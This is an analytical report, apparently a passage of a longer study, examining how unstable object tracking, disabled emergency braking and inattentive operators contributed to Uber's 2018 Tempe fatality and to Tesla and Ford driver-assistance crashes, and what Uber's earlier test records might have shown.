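A physical test supports the general conclusion. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the Tempe speed toward a motorised dummy that crossed the road pushing a bicycle. The NTSB reports that the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it, but gives no impact speeds or number of runs. In tests by Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, a Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment avoided an adult crossing the road when the car was travelling at up to 37 mph, which is slower than the Tempe car.

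David Zuby, chief research officer at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, reached a similar conclusion in August 2018, more than a year before the NTSB's final report. In an interview carried by Claims Journal (2018), he said Herzberg might have lived if the system had been able to intervene. Together, the tests make a lower impact speed likely and a complete miss plausible.

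Leaving City Safety on would have required some engineering. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other. The brake module also had no way to choose between commands from the two systems. Volvo therefore let Uber's software switch City Safety off whenever that software took control.

Uber had solved these problems by December 2018 by moving its radars to another frequency and working out with Volvo which system should take priority when. City Safety then stayed on during automated driving. In the months before the crash, Uber could have delayed testing until it had done that work, or made its own software brake at least as well as the system it had switched off.

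### An operator watching the road

The operator was the remaining safeguard, and she looked down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start responding.

The lower figure allows for the bend in the road. When the software first detected Herzberg, the car was still coming out of a long left-hand curve, and drivers on a curve don't usually look outside their lane. The car reached the straight section 3.9 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculates that an operator could have waited 1.9 seconds from that point before braking fully and still have stopped in time.

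This estimate seems cautious. It appears to subtract the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time left until impact, but a braking car covers less ground in that time than one holding its speed. From 44 mph, at the 0.92 g that police considered possible, the car would have needed about 70 feet to stop, a distance it covered in 1.1 seconds without braking. Allowing for some delay in the brakes, the operator could have had closer to two and a half seconds from the end of the curve to start braking.

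Tempe police were more definite, calling the crash "entirely avoidable", according to The Star's *Uber driver was streaming Hulu show just before self-driving car crash* (2018). In their report, quoted by KTAR, they wrote that it "would not have occurred" if the operator had been monitoring the car and road. They estimated that she could have stopped 42 feet short of Herzberg, ABC10 reported.

In *Death By Uber Part 2*, Green disputes the calculations behind those statements. Police found that a driver could see an officer standing with a bicycle near the travel lanes from 637 feet away. They then reduced this to 143 feet to allow for drivers who aren't expecting a pedestrian. A car travelling at 44 mph covers that distance in 2.2 seconds. The police used a reaction time of half a second, which is about what the 42-foot margin requires.

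Green first objects that the officer was standing in the wrong place. Herzberg reached that spot only 3.4 seconds before impact, when the car was much closer than 637 feet. Green puts the car 322 feet away, but multiplying his own figures gives 222 feet, which makes his objection stronger. When the car was 637 feet away, Herzberg was probably still on the median.

He also criticises the half-second reaction time. Police measured it from when the operator's eyes rose above the dashboard to the impact, before she had done anything measurable. A handbook the police relied on suggests 0.6 to 1.25 seconds after a driver has detected an obstacle. With 143 feet available and 70 needed for braking, a driver would have had about 1.1 seconds to react, so one at the slow end of that range might still have hit the pedestrian.

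Green then applies the police reductions to a sight distance of 350 feet, which leaves 79 feet and almost no time to react. This step is much weaker. The NTSB gives 350 feet as the distance between the car and Herzberg when the software first detected her, and says the operator had a clear view at that point. It never measured 350 feet as the furthest distance at which a driver could see her, so there is no good reason to apply the reductions to it.

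His other argument, which is stronger, is that someone walking toward a collision from the side stays at nearly the same angle in the driver's view, so there is little apparent movement to attract attention until the last second. Herzberg came from the left and wore dark clothing. An attentive driver might have noticed her late, and the NTSB says only that such a driver would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Even a late response would probably have lowered the impact speed.

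We also can't expect someone supervising an automated car to pay as much attention as an attentive driver. The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and the NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring systems that rarely fail. Lina Karam, a computer engineering professor, told KJZZ (2018) that Uber's rules contradicted each other, because the company relied on an attentive operator while requiring her to monitor data inside the car.

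But the records suggest more than a natural lapse in attention. While the car was moving, the operator spent 34 percent of the time looking toward the bottom of the centre console. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. She told the NTSB that she had been using Uber's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data show no interaction. Green reports another explanation, that she was only listening to the show and was looking at a work messaging app on a different phone. If so, Uber would be more responsible for the distraction, but she still wasn't watching the road.

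Uber could have made the lapse less likely. It had removed the second crew member from its cars about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely checked the videos of its operators. When they did check, mostly after reports of a possible violation, they found 18 people breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of this operator.

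### Whether the instability was a cause

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the "failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the automated system because her phone distracted her. It listed three contributing failures by Uber, all of which it traced to an "inadequate safety culture": "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures", "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators" and a "lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency". The other two contributing factors were "the impaired pedestrian's crossing" outside a crosswalk and Arizona's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing".

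The statement doesn't mention label changes or the loss of motion history, and neither does the concurring statement by the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg. Sumwalt's (2019) testimony to a Senate committee, *Highly Automated Vehicles*, summarised the crash by pointing to Uber's safety culture and the disabled Volvo systems. The board came closest to addressing them in a separate finding that Uber had not adequately managed the risk of its software's limitations, including the software's inability to classify Herzberg correctly and predict her path.

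This is because the board expects unfinished software in test vehicles to make mistakes, and asks why nobody had arranged for something else to catch them. That is a sensible way to produce safety recommendations. The board does not assign fault or legal liability, and its probable cause does not measure how much each technical fault contributed.

The instability was arguably a cause. According to the NTSB, the software predicted the victim's path wrongly because it never identified her as a pedestrian, discarded her tracking history when the label changed, and could not give a pedestrian the goal of crossing midblock. If the software had been able to act on sideways motion, keeping her history would have given it a much earlier and more stable warning.

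The case against blaming the instability is that the prediction was also wrong when the label was steady. A permanent label of "other" or "bicycle" would probably have led to the same late recognition. Several measures unrelated to label stability might also have prevented the death, including Volvo's automatic emergency braking and an operator who was watching the road.

Changing one factor at a time can hide the effect of overlapping faults, because fixing one leaves the other in place. Keeping the object's history may not help while lane goals still determine the path, and removing the lane goals may not help enough while resets keep interrupting the speed estimate. It would be wrong to conclude from this that neither fault mattered. The instability can fairly be called a contributing cause of the failed prediction, but the log falls far short of showing that it was the cause of the death.

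Green argues that the NTSB put too much weight on the operator. He says that its conclusion contradicts its own analysis of how badly people supervise automation, and that safety investigators tend to blame whoever was closest to the accident. He also notes that the operator agreed to plead guilty to endangerment, while Arizona assigned Uber no blame. His argument is a good reason to assign more responsibility to Uber, but it doesn't make the changing labels more important, because Uber had also chosen to test with one operator, disable Volvo's automatic emergency braking and stop its own software from braking to make a crash less severe.

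## Testing the explanation on Tesla's crossing-trailer crashes

In Tempe, the sensors detected Elaine Herzberg early, but Uber's software failed to predict where she would go. Two Tesla drivers died in Florida, in 2016 and 2019, when their cars drove under trailers crossing the road. People often explain those deaths in the same way, but a car might not brake for a crossing truck for at least three reasons: it never detected the truck, it detected the truck only intermittently, or it detected the truck but had no braking function that responds to crossing traffic.

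A full log would show which of these explanations is right. If the car never detected the truck, the log would contain no track for it. If the car detected it intermittently, the log would contain a track with gaps, or several short tracks. If a design limit kept the car from braking, the log would contain a steady track of a truck crossing the road, with no request to brake. Nobody has published such a log for either crash, so the evidence consists of investigators' summaries and what Tesla told them.

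### Williston, 2016

On the afternoon of May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph near Williston, Florida, hit the side of a semitrailer that was turning left across its lanes. The car passed under the trailer and lost its roof, and the driver died. The weather was clear. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) calculates from the shape of the road that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other.

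The car's records favour the first explanation, that the car never detected the truck. The NTSB found "no record indicating that the Tesla's automation system identified the truck" as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. The cruise control had detected a vehicle ahead seven times during the trip, but not in the last 95 seconds. Forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking were switched on, but neither activated.

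The car's records support the conclusion that the system as a whole never identified the truck, but they can't rule out a few brief detections by one sensor. Tesla gave investigators 53 variables covering the 42 hours before the crash, including speed, steering angle and the distance to a vehicle ahead. That distance might stay blank if the camera detected nothing, or if it detected part of the trailer for a few frames and the software never classified it as a vehicle to follow. Investigators also recovered camera images from the car's memory card, but these came from an earlier, unrelated event.

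Strong evidence also points to a design limit. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the report on its defect investigation after the crash, explains that the car would brake automatically only if the camera and radar agreed. The camera's Mobileye processing chip classified objects using a large set of images of the backs of vehicles. The side of a trailer was not a true target in that set. The radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car.

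Tesla was not unusual in this. NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers about their automatic braking, and none said its systems up to the 2016 model year were designed to brake for crossing traffic. On a test track, neither a Model S nor a Mercedes C300 responded effectively to a dummy vehicle that crossed or turned across its path. An earlier research project on automatic braking reported that in such tests the target was "usually recognized very late or not at all".

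The two explanations overlap here, because a camera system that learned from the backs of vehicles could easily fail to detect the side of one. The NTSB combines them when it concludes that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck".

However, with cruise control on, the car could also brake for an object that the camera detected in its path but could not classify as a vehicle, if the radar detected it too. A trailer blocking the lane would seem to qualify, so the design limit doesn't fully explain why the car failed to treat it as an unknown obstacle. At least one sensor presumably did not report the trailer, or reported it too late, but neither agency says which.

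NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It added that Autopilot's design had let the car driver disengage from driving for long periods. During 37 minutes of Autopilot use on that trip, the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

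### Delray Beach, 2019

Almost three years later, at 6:17 a.m. on March 1, 2019, a Tesla Model 3 hit a trailer crossing a highway in Delray Beach. The car was travelling at 69 mph, 14 mph over the limit, and the truck at about 11 mph. It was just before dawn, with some light in the sky but no street lighting near the intersection.

The driver switched on Autopilot in two steps, cruise control 12.3 seconds before impact and Autosteer 9.9 seconds before. The car detected no force from his hands on the wheel during the last 7.7 seconds. According to the NTSB, the car gave no collision warning and did not brake automatically, and the driver did not brake or steer to avoid the crash. The car also did not warn him to hold the wheel, because at that speed the first such warning would have come only after about 25 seconds.

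For the Delray Beach crash, unlike the one at Williston, Tesla told investigators what the car's perception system had done. According to the NTSB, Tesla said the vision system "did not consistently detect and track the truck as an object or threat" and that the camera and radar never matched on an object. The case for unstable perception at Delray Beach rests on those two statements.

"Consistently" suggests that the vision software detected the truck at least some of the time, since the word would be unnecessary if it had never detected the truck. But the statement doesn't include the frequency, distance or label of any detections. The software could have detected the truck in scattered frames, or only once, just before impact. It could also have tracked an object for a while without treating it as a threat. The missing radar match is just as hard to interpret. The radar may have detected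 nothing, the software may have discarded the radar's detections, or the two sensors may have placed the truck in different positions.

No published source shows that the software repeatedly switched the truck's label back and forth in either Florida crash, or that it discarded the truck's motion history as Uber's software did. Nobody has released a frame-by-frame log. Tesla gave the NTSB vehicle log data, about six seconds of video from the forward camera and still images from all eight cameras. The published images show the road ahead, but not what the software detected.

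Any system that reacted only after the truck entered the car's path would have had little time to stop the car. The car hit the trailer just behind its midpoint, which was about 42 feet behind the front of the truck. The truck was moving at 11 mph, or 16.1 feet per second, so its front had crossed the car's path 42 / 16.1 ≈ 2.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 263 feet away. A car braking at 0.8 times gravity needs about 199 feet to stop from 69 mph, and at that speed the car covered 199 feet in 2.0 seconds. That left about 0.6 seconds to detect the truck, confirm it and start braking in time to stop. Later braking could still have reduced the impact speed or let more of the trailer pass.

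Tesla also told the NTSB that the car's collision warning and automatic emergency braking were not designed to activate for crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speeds. The agency accepted this and attributed the lack of warning and braking to design limitations. If Tesla's description is accurate, these limitations are enough to explain why the system did not command braking, and even perfect tracking would not have changed the outcome unless the braking function could act on it.

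The public record doesn't settle whether the design limit was a separate rule in the software. If the software ignored crossing vehicles regardless of what the sensors detected, the missing match between camera and radar made no difference. But "not designed for crossing traffic" could also mean that Tesla had never trained or tested the system for it, and that the system would have braked if the camera and radar had both detected the same obstacle. In that case, the sensor failures were how the design limit took effect.

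Complete non-detection fits the Delray Beach crash least well of the three explanations, given Tesla's wording. Intermittent detection probably occurred, but nobody outside the investigation can tell whether it affected the outcome.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It named three contributing factors: Autopilot's design let the driver stop paying attention, Tesla did not limit its use to suitable roads, and NHTSA had no method for checking that manufacturers set such limits.

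Tesla says the driver decides where to use a driver-assistance system. During the investigation of another fatal crash, it told the NTSB that Autopilot can be used safely on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stays attentive and ready to take over. This seems to conflict with Tesla's owner's manual, which described the system as designed for limited-access highways without cross traffic. The road at Delray Beach had 34 intersecting roads and driveways within five miles, but the software did not prevent the driver from using Autopilot there.

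### How requiring two sensors to agree can prevent braking

Intermittent detection could most plausibly have contributed to the Delray Beach crash through Tesla's rule that the camera and radar must agree. Tesla hasn't published the details of its version, but systems with such a rule generally work as follows.

The camera and radar each produce a list of objects. The software then searches the two lists for pairs close enough in position and speed to be the same object. Only a matched pair can become a candidate for emergency braking. The software then estimates the time to collision and may wait for the match to last several frames before it brakes.

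Suppose the camera detects a truck in 60 percent of frames and the radar in 30 percent, and that their misses are unrelated. Both detect it in

0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18

or 18 percent of frames. If the software requires three matched frames in a row, the chance that any given three will qualify is 0.18³, or about 0.6 percent. Over two seconds at ten frames per second, the car has about an 8 percent chance of getting three matches in a row. With the same three-frame requirement but only the camera, the chance would be 93 percent.

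In the 0.6 seconds available at Delray Beach, the chances would be about 2 percent with both sensors and 48 percent with the camera alone. These percentages are invented, and real misses tend to cluster, because software that misses a shape in one frame will probably miss it in the next. But the example shows how a truck can appear repeatedly in a log without the car ever braking for it.

Manufacturers accept this risk because the same multiplication reduces false alarms, which can cause crashes by making a car brake hard on a highway for no reason. If the camera falsely detects an obstacle in 2 percent of frames and the radar in 5 percent, they would agree by chance in only 0.1 percent.

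A crossing trailer is difficult for this kind of rule to handle. It has almost no speed along the road, so on radar it approaches at about the same rate as a sign or a bridge, and designers have good reason to discount reflections from those. The camera image shows the long side of a trailer with space underneath.

According to Tesla, no radar and camera detections matched at Delray Beach. If the radar never reported the truck, even a steady camera track would not have produced a match. We could blame the camera's inconsistency only if we knew that the radar had reported the truck when the camera missed it. Storing a few frames of detections might then have helped, by letting the software match a radar detection with a recent camera detection. Preserving motion history through label changes, as Uber's later software did, would help only if label changes had interrupted the track, and there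 is no evidence that they did.

### What recovered Tesla computers have shown

Some data on other Tesla crashes comes from the cars' own computers. In 2024, The Wall Street Journal matched state crash reports with the more than 1,000 crashes that Tesla had reported to NHTSA, and pieced together details of 222. In 31 of those, a car on Autopilot failed to stop or yield for an obstacle in front of it, and in another 44 the car veered suddenly. These counts describe what the cars did, and the perception failures behind them could be quite different.

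Steven Hendrickson died when his Model 3 hit an overturned truck in Fontana, California, at about 2:30 a.m. on May 5, 2021. An expert who analysed the video and partial data for the Journal suggested that Tesla had not trained the software on images of an overturned double trailer. Tesla says the car warned Hendrickson 19 times to keep his hands on the wheel and began braking before impact. If the car did brake, the software must have responded to something, so it seems more likely that it recognised the truck late than that it never recognised it.

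The Journal also obtained raw data from an anonymous hacker for a 2021 crash near Los Angeles. One of the car's cameras detected a crashed pickup truck on the road but another did not, and the car hit the truck at full speed. The data is good evidence that the two cameras disagreed, but it doesn't show whether either camera's detections came and went over time.

John Bernal, who labelled images for Tesla, told the Journal that poorly calibrated cameras could produce such disagreements, placing the same truck correctly in one view and six feet too far forward or back in another. Tesla fired Bernal in 2022 after he posted videos of Autopilot failures, and he was describing images he had labelled, not the data from this crash. But an error of that size could make a rule that compares positions fail, even if every camera detected the truck in every frame.

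The most detailed public account of perception data from a fatal Tesla crash comes from a lawsuit over a crash in Key Largo, Florida. On April 25, 2019, eight weeks after the Delray Beach crash, a Model S on Autopilot reached the end of a road and hit a parked truck while its driver was looking for a dropped phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing by the truck, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

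The car had automatically uploaded a "collision snapshot" to Tesla that included a record of what its cameras had detected. Tesla said for years that it did not have this data. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker working with the plaintiffs found it in 2024, in a copy of the memory from the car's Autopilot computer. The data was marked for deletion, and the memory also held confirmation that Tesla had received the upload. Tesla then said that the data had been on its servers all along. Its lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety, and the judge did not find enough evidence that Tesla had intentionally failed to produce it.

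At the 2025 trial, the jury watched a video the hacker had made from the data. It showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet away. A car at 60 mph would cover those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The video also showed the car planning a path through the parked truck.

Those two detections aren't enough to tell whether perception was stable. Thadani and Siddiqui don't say whether the car detected the truck or the pedestrian continuously, or what labels it used between the two frames. Detecting a "vehicle" and then a "pedestrian" is no reason to think the car relabeled one object, because a truck and people were both there.

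The video makes complete non-detection very unlikely at Key Largo. The car detected a vehicle and a person but still planned a path through the truck. Since the truck was parked, a design limit on handling crossing traffic can't explain this, though a limit on braking at high speed might.

Tesla's lawyer argued that the data showed the driver could have reacted in time if he had been paying attention, while the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that it showed the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending. The jury found Tesla 33 percent liable and responsible for $243 million in damages. Tesla said it would appeal and asked the judge to throw out the verdict or order a new trial.

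The case also suggests that better evidence about Delray Beach may exist, because at least one Tesla was saving and uploading its software's detections after a crash that same spring. Tesla must have had some basis for saying that the vision system did not track the truck consistently at Delray Beach, and the data behind that statement could show whether the detections flickered or came late.

### Federal findings on later driver-assistance crashes

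Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. Disagreement between camera and radar cannot explain why a car without radar failed to brake, so the explanation for Delray Beach may not apply to later trailer crashes, such as the one near Warrenton, Virginia, in 2023. Investigators need to establish which sensors and software each car was using.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers this newer camera-only design. FSD, or Full Self-Driving, is Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system, and the agency is investigating whether the system detects when glare or airborne dust has degraded its view. The investigation began with four crashes, and by March 2026 the agency had identified nine, one of them fatal. While reviewing Tesla's responses, NHTSA found additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD "lost track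 of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path".

That phrase covers both intermittent detection and complete non-detection, and NHTSA has not published frame-level data that would show which happened in each crash. That month, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to the system for detecting poor visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it.

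The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) does include a short perception log, from a Ford. In the early hours of March 3, 2024, a Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver-assistance system, hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra on a highway in Philadelphia at 72 mph. The Elantra's driver died, as did the driver of a Toyota Prius stopped in front of it. The log combines camera and radar data, and has an entry every fifth of a second:

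| Seconds before impact | Vehicle reported ahead | Sideways position | Reported state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 71 metres away | 4.65 metres to the right | Moving |
| 1.8 | 71 metres away | 5.05 metres to the right | Moving |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | None | None | "Moving", by default |
| 0.4 | 15 metres away | 0.45 metres to the left | Stationary |
| 0.2 | 8 metres away | 0.75 metres to the left | Stationary |

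The system's confidence in its detection was 0 in every row. Automatic emergency braking required 5, the highest level.

The log's other columns suggest that the moving vehicle the software detected first and the stationary one it detected later were two different vehicles. At 2.0 seconds, the software placed the moving vehicle 71 metres ahead in the next lane, while the Elantra was about 64 metres ahead in the Ford's own lane. The logged time for the Ford to reach the moving vehicle was 7.3 seconds, which implies a closing speed of about 22 mph. That vehicle was therefore travelling at about 49 mph, and was probably a car passing the stopped ones. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds the software found no vehicle, and the entries read "moving" because the software enters that word by default.

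The log therefore suggests that the Ford detected the Elantra late, and it contains no sign that the Elantra's label kept changing. The Ford first reported a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact and requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds. However, the published data covers only the last two seconds, so it can't show whether the Ford had detected the Elantra earlier and then lost it. At 71 mph, the Ford needed about 64 metres to stop at 0.8 times gravity, so the log begins at roughly the last moment when full braking could have prevented the crash.

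Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems combining radar and cameras to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake at high speed at night. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow for stationary vehicles, because it might brake for a sign or a bridge. Ford defines a stationary vehicle as one that the sensors have never registered as moving.

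Under that definition, motion history matters differently than under Uber's rule. If the software tracks a car as it slows to a stop, then loses the track and creates a new one without the earlier movement, the car counts as never having moved and the cruise control ignores it. Nothing in the Philadelphia log shows that this happened, but an engineer reviewing a similar crash should check for it.

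The NTSB attributed the Philadelphia crash mainly to the Ford driver's impairment by alcohol and her distraction, probably by her phone. For a fatal BlueCruise crash in San Antonio a week earlier, it did list the system's inability to detect and respond to a stationary vehicle as a contributing factor. But San Antonio has no detection log, because the module that should have stored one recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power might have prevented the recording. Federal rules don't require carmakers to record this kind of data, and the NTSB has recommended that NHTSA require new cars with partial automation to record how the system was operating, including its alerts and faults.

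## Searching Uber's records from before the crash

Missing logs limit what anyone can learn from the Tesla and Ford crashes, but Uber had extensive records from before its crash. By March 2018 its test fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Cameras recorded the road, operators marked odd events on a tablet, and supervisors debriefed the operators after each shift. If the software had been discarding people's motion history on those drives, there should be a trace of it in those records. Only Uber could check, because Arizona had collected no safety information from the companies testing there, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

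Whether a search would have worked depends on what prompted each record. A crash report is written only after a collision, and an operator adds a tag only after noticing something odd. The system could change an object's label on every trip without either happening, and only the raw data would show it.

### The 37 earlier crashes and incidents

Uber gave the NTSB its crash history for September 2016 to March 2018. It lists 37 crashes and incidents, excluding the Tempe death, in which a test car was in autonomous mode. The NTSB's count covers Uber's whole test fleet, although IEEE Spectrum attributes all 37 to the 40 cars based in Tempe. The last column below lists what an investigator might look for in the car's log of each event.

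| What happened | Number | What to look for in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the test car from behind | 25 | Whether the test car had just braked, and for what |
| Another vehicle sideswiped the test car | 8 | Whether the software had predicted the other vehicle's path |
| The test car hit a bent bicycle-lane bollard that stuck out into its lane | 1 | How the software labeled the bollard, and when it became an obstacle |
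| The operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car | 1 | What the software had planned to do about the oncoming vehicle |
| A passing pedestrian damaged the stopped test car | 2 | Probably nothing useful |

The NTSB doesn't describe any of these as a case of changing labels, but its descriptions are at most two sentences long and mainly cover who hit whom.

The 25 crashes in which another driver rear-ended a test car deserve the closest look, because a car that brakes for something that isn't there is more likely to be hit from behind. The published breakdown doesn't separate test cars that were waiting at a light from those that had just slowed for no visible reason. An engineer with the logs could have separated them, then checked whether the software had just reclassified the object that triggered the braking.

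The bollard only partly blocked the lane, as Herzberg did 1.5 seconds before the Tempe impact. Uber's software had no label for bollards, so it presumably classified this one as "other". A November 2018 Business Insider investigation of Uber's self-driving unit cites an internal email saying that the software could not always determine how to respond to a partial blockage. Unlike Herzberg, however, a bollard doesn't move, so discarding its motion history loses no useful information.

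The published account of the parked-car crash covers only what the operator did. The software might have been about to brake or predicting that the oncoming vehicle would stay in its own lane.

### What operators could tag

According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report*, operators had to tag errors and near misses. While the car was moving, they could use one or two taps to tag an event outside (such as a stopped school bus), an unusual action by the software, or a problem with equipment in the car. If an operator took over, two icons appeared for ten seconds. "Critical" meant a potentially hazardous situation, and "Autonomy" meant a harmless one, usually odd behaviour by the software.

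The tablet showed operators the route and the car's movement along it, and the NTSB mentions no display of labels or predicted paths. Operators could therefore tag what they saw the car do. If a man crossed midblock far enough ahead that the car passed well behind him, the software might have relabeled him repeatedly, as it did Herzberg, but the car would still have driven smoothly and the operator would have had nothing to tag.

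According to the NTSB, Uber also expected operators to intervene in an emergency only if a collision was imminent, and to leave misclassified objects to the software. This makes sense for a company trying to learn how its software behaves, but it meant that a wrong label would rarely lead to a disengagement unless it had nearly caused a crash.

A takeover can also hide a software fault. If an operator sees someone stepping off the median and brakes early, the log records a "Critical" entry, but the entry doesn't show whether the software would have braked by itself. To find out, an engineer has to check the recording for what the software was predicting when the operator took over.

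Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had a better source, a second employee who sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, monitoring the car's path and noting unexpected actions. Business Insider reports that this person also handled the car's prompts to identify objects on the road. The NTSB doesn't mention such prompts. If Uber kept them, they would be the closest thing to a list of objects that the software had trouble labeling.

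After that, one person had to both supervise the car and do the tagging. A software engineer told Business Insider that this was like looking at a phone 10 to 15 percent of the time. Shifts lasted eight and a half hours or more and usually ended with a debrief of 10 to 15 minutes. Tempe had 16 supervisors for 254 operators. Former operators told CityLab (2018) that they worked long hours with little stimulus, though Uber had dismissed two of them for safety infractions. Under those conditions, operators probably failed to tag some events they could have seen.

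### Too many takeovers to search by hand

Uber's cars needed human help very often. Mother Jones' *Uber Really Shouldn’t Be In the Driverless Car Business* (2018) quotes a New York Times report that Uber was struggling in March 2018 to meet its target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona. Smart Cities Dive reports that Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, told executives in an email that month that takeovers happened every one to three miles. The two figures may count different kinds of takeover.

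A year earlier, the fleet was driving just over 20,000 miles a week, according to Fortune (2017). At that mileage, one takeover every 13 miles would mean about 1,500 takeovers a week, and Miller's rate would mean between 6,700 and 20,000. Uber's competitor Cruise reported a 2016 rate of 18.5 disengagements per 1,000 miles, which would mean 370 a week at the same mileage.

Most of these takeovers probably had nothing to do with unstable labels. The New York Times reported that the cars had trouble in construction zones and near tall vehicles, such as big rigs. An engineer looking for cases of people crossing midblock would have had to search thousands of entries whose tags recorded little more than whether the situation was hazardous.

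The takeover records may also have gaps where they would be most useful. Uber, like the rest of the industry, treated miles driven without human help as a sign of progress. Its later safety report said that some of its measures had created "perverse incentives", and Business Insider explains that employees might feel pressure not to take control even when they should.

Uber's staff also regularly reviewed segments of video from the cars' cameras while developing the software. The video alone would show only a pedestrian crossing the road, so to spot the fault, a reviewer would also need to see how the software classified the pedestrian from frame to frame. The NTSB doesn't say how Uber chose the segments or whether reviewers saw these classifications.

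### False alarms as a possible early sign

The most suggestive hint of earlier trouble is the worry about false alarms that led Uber to add its one-second hold on braking.

Unstable labels could produce alarms of this kind. Suppose someone is standing just inside the edge of the car's lane, well ahead, and the software labels them "other" and plans a path around them. If the label changes to "bicycle", the software may assign them the goal of travelling along the lane and predict a conflict that requires hard braking. A tenth of a second later, the label changes back and the conflict disappears. In Tempe, where the danger was real, the change to "bicycle" 1.2 seconds before impact set off an emergency in much the same way.

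A short hold is well suited to filtering out false alarms because, according to the NTSB, it let the software abandon a severe manoeuvre if the hazard resolved itself or proved false. If label changes caused some of the alarms, Uber was treating as a nuisance the same instability that later disrupted its prediction of Herzberg's path. However, the NTSB doesn't say what caused the false alarms, and there are other plausible causes.

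Uber employees told Business Insider that the software sometimes mistook the shadows of tree branches for moving objects, and that the car would then stop, call for remote assistance or drop out of autonomous mode. The problem came up for weeks at meetings where Jon Thomason, the vice president of software, decided which faults to fix first. Uber denied that its cars stopped for shadows and said they stopped for actual branches.

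Mistaking a shadow for an object is a different fault from repeatedly changing a real person's label, but the story suggests that errors got attention when people in the car noticed them. A car that stops for a shadow annoys everyone in it. If the software wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will stay put, the car keeps driving, and nobody notices the error unless the pedestrian is on a collision course.

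Business Insider also quotes an email from November 2017 in which engineers announced that they were turning off emergency manoeuvres such as slamming on the brakes. They said these manoeuvres had "real-world risk" if the operator didn't take over in time and other drivers weren't attentive. The engineers don't mention false alarms or labels in the quoted passage. A few weeks later, they restored some of the car's ability to swerve, but not to brake hard.

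Uber's experience after removing the hold weakly supports a link to unstable labels. Uber shortened the hold gradually before dropping it, and told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. By then the software also kept motion history through label changes, which could have made its predictions steadier. However, Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph. At that speed, a car with Uber's new braking limits can stop in about 11 metres, compared with about 42 metres for the Tempe car under the old limits. A false object therefore has to appear much closer to the car to cause an emergency.

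Soon after the crash, Uber reportedly blamed the code that decides whether to avoid an object in the car's path (Meyer, 2018, *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn’t Prevent the Deadly Arizona*). But according to the log published later, the software predicted no conflict for most of the approach, which places the failure at an earlier stage of processing. Engineers working from the first diagnosis might have searched records of old drives for obstacles that the car had wrongly dismissed, and overlooked people whose paths it had wrongly predicted.

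### Warnings from inside the company

On March 13, 2018, five days before the crash, Miller sent an 890-word email to Eric Meyhofer, the head of the self-driving unit, as well as Thomason and five other executives and lawyers. The Information later published it. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator's poor behaviour or the technology. According to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018), The Information verified the claims with current and former employees.

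Miller's figures are hard to reconcile with the list of 37 crashes and incidents. Gizmodo quotes him as writing that a car suffered damage "nearly every other day in February". That would be about 14 times in one month, while the list averages two crashes and incidents a month. Miller may have included damage that happened while a human was driving, which the list excludes. Uber's list may also have been incomplete.

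Some of Miller's examples were events that a list of collisions can easily miss. In one, another driver had to take evasive action to avoid a self-driving Uber, according to Alphr's *Uber aware cars were “routinely in accidents” just days before fatal accident*. In another, a car drove along a sidewalk in Pittsburgh. *Self-driving Uber swerved onto Pittsburgh sidewalk just days before fatal crash* (Linder, 2018) reports Miller's allegation that Uber "essentially ignored" the incident for days. Neither event fits any category in the list of 37. A near miss with a pedestrian could be missing for the same reason, and it would be one of the best events to check for unstable labels.

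Uber told Linder that a manager had replied to Miller and promised to look into his claims, and that the company included his concerns in its safety review after the crash.

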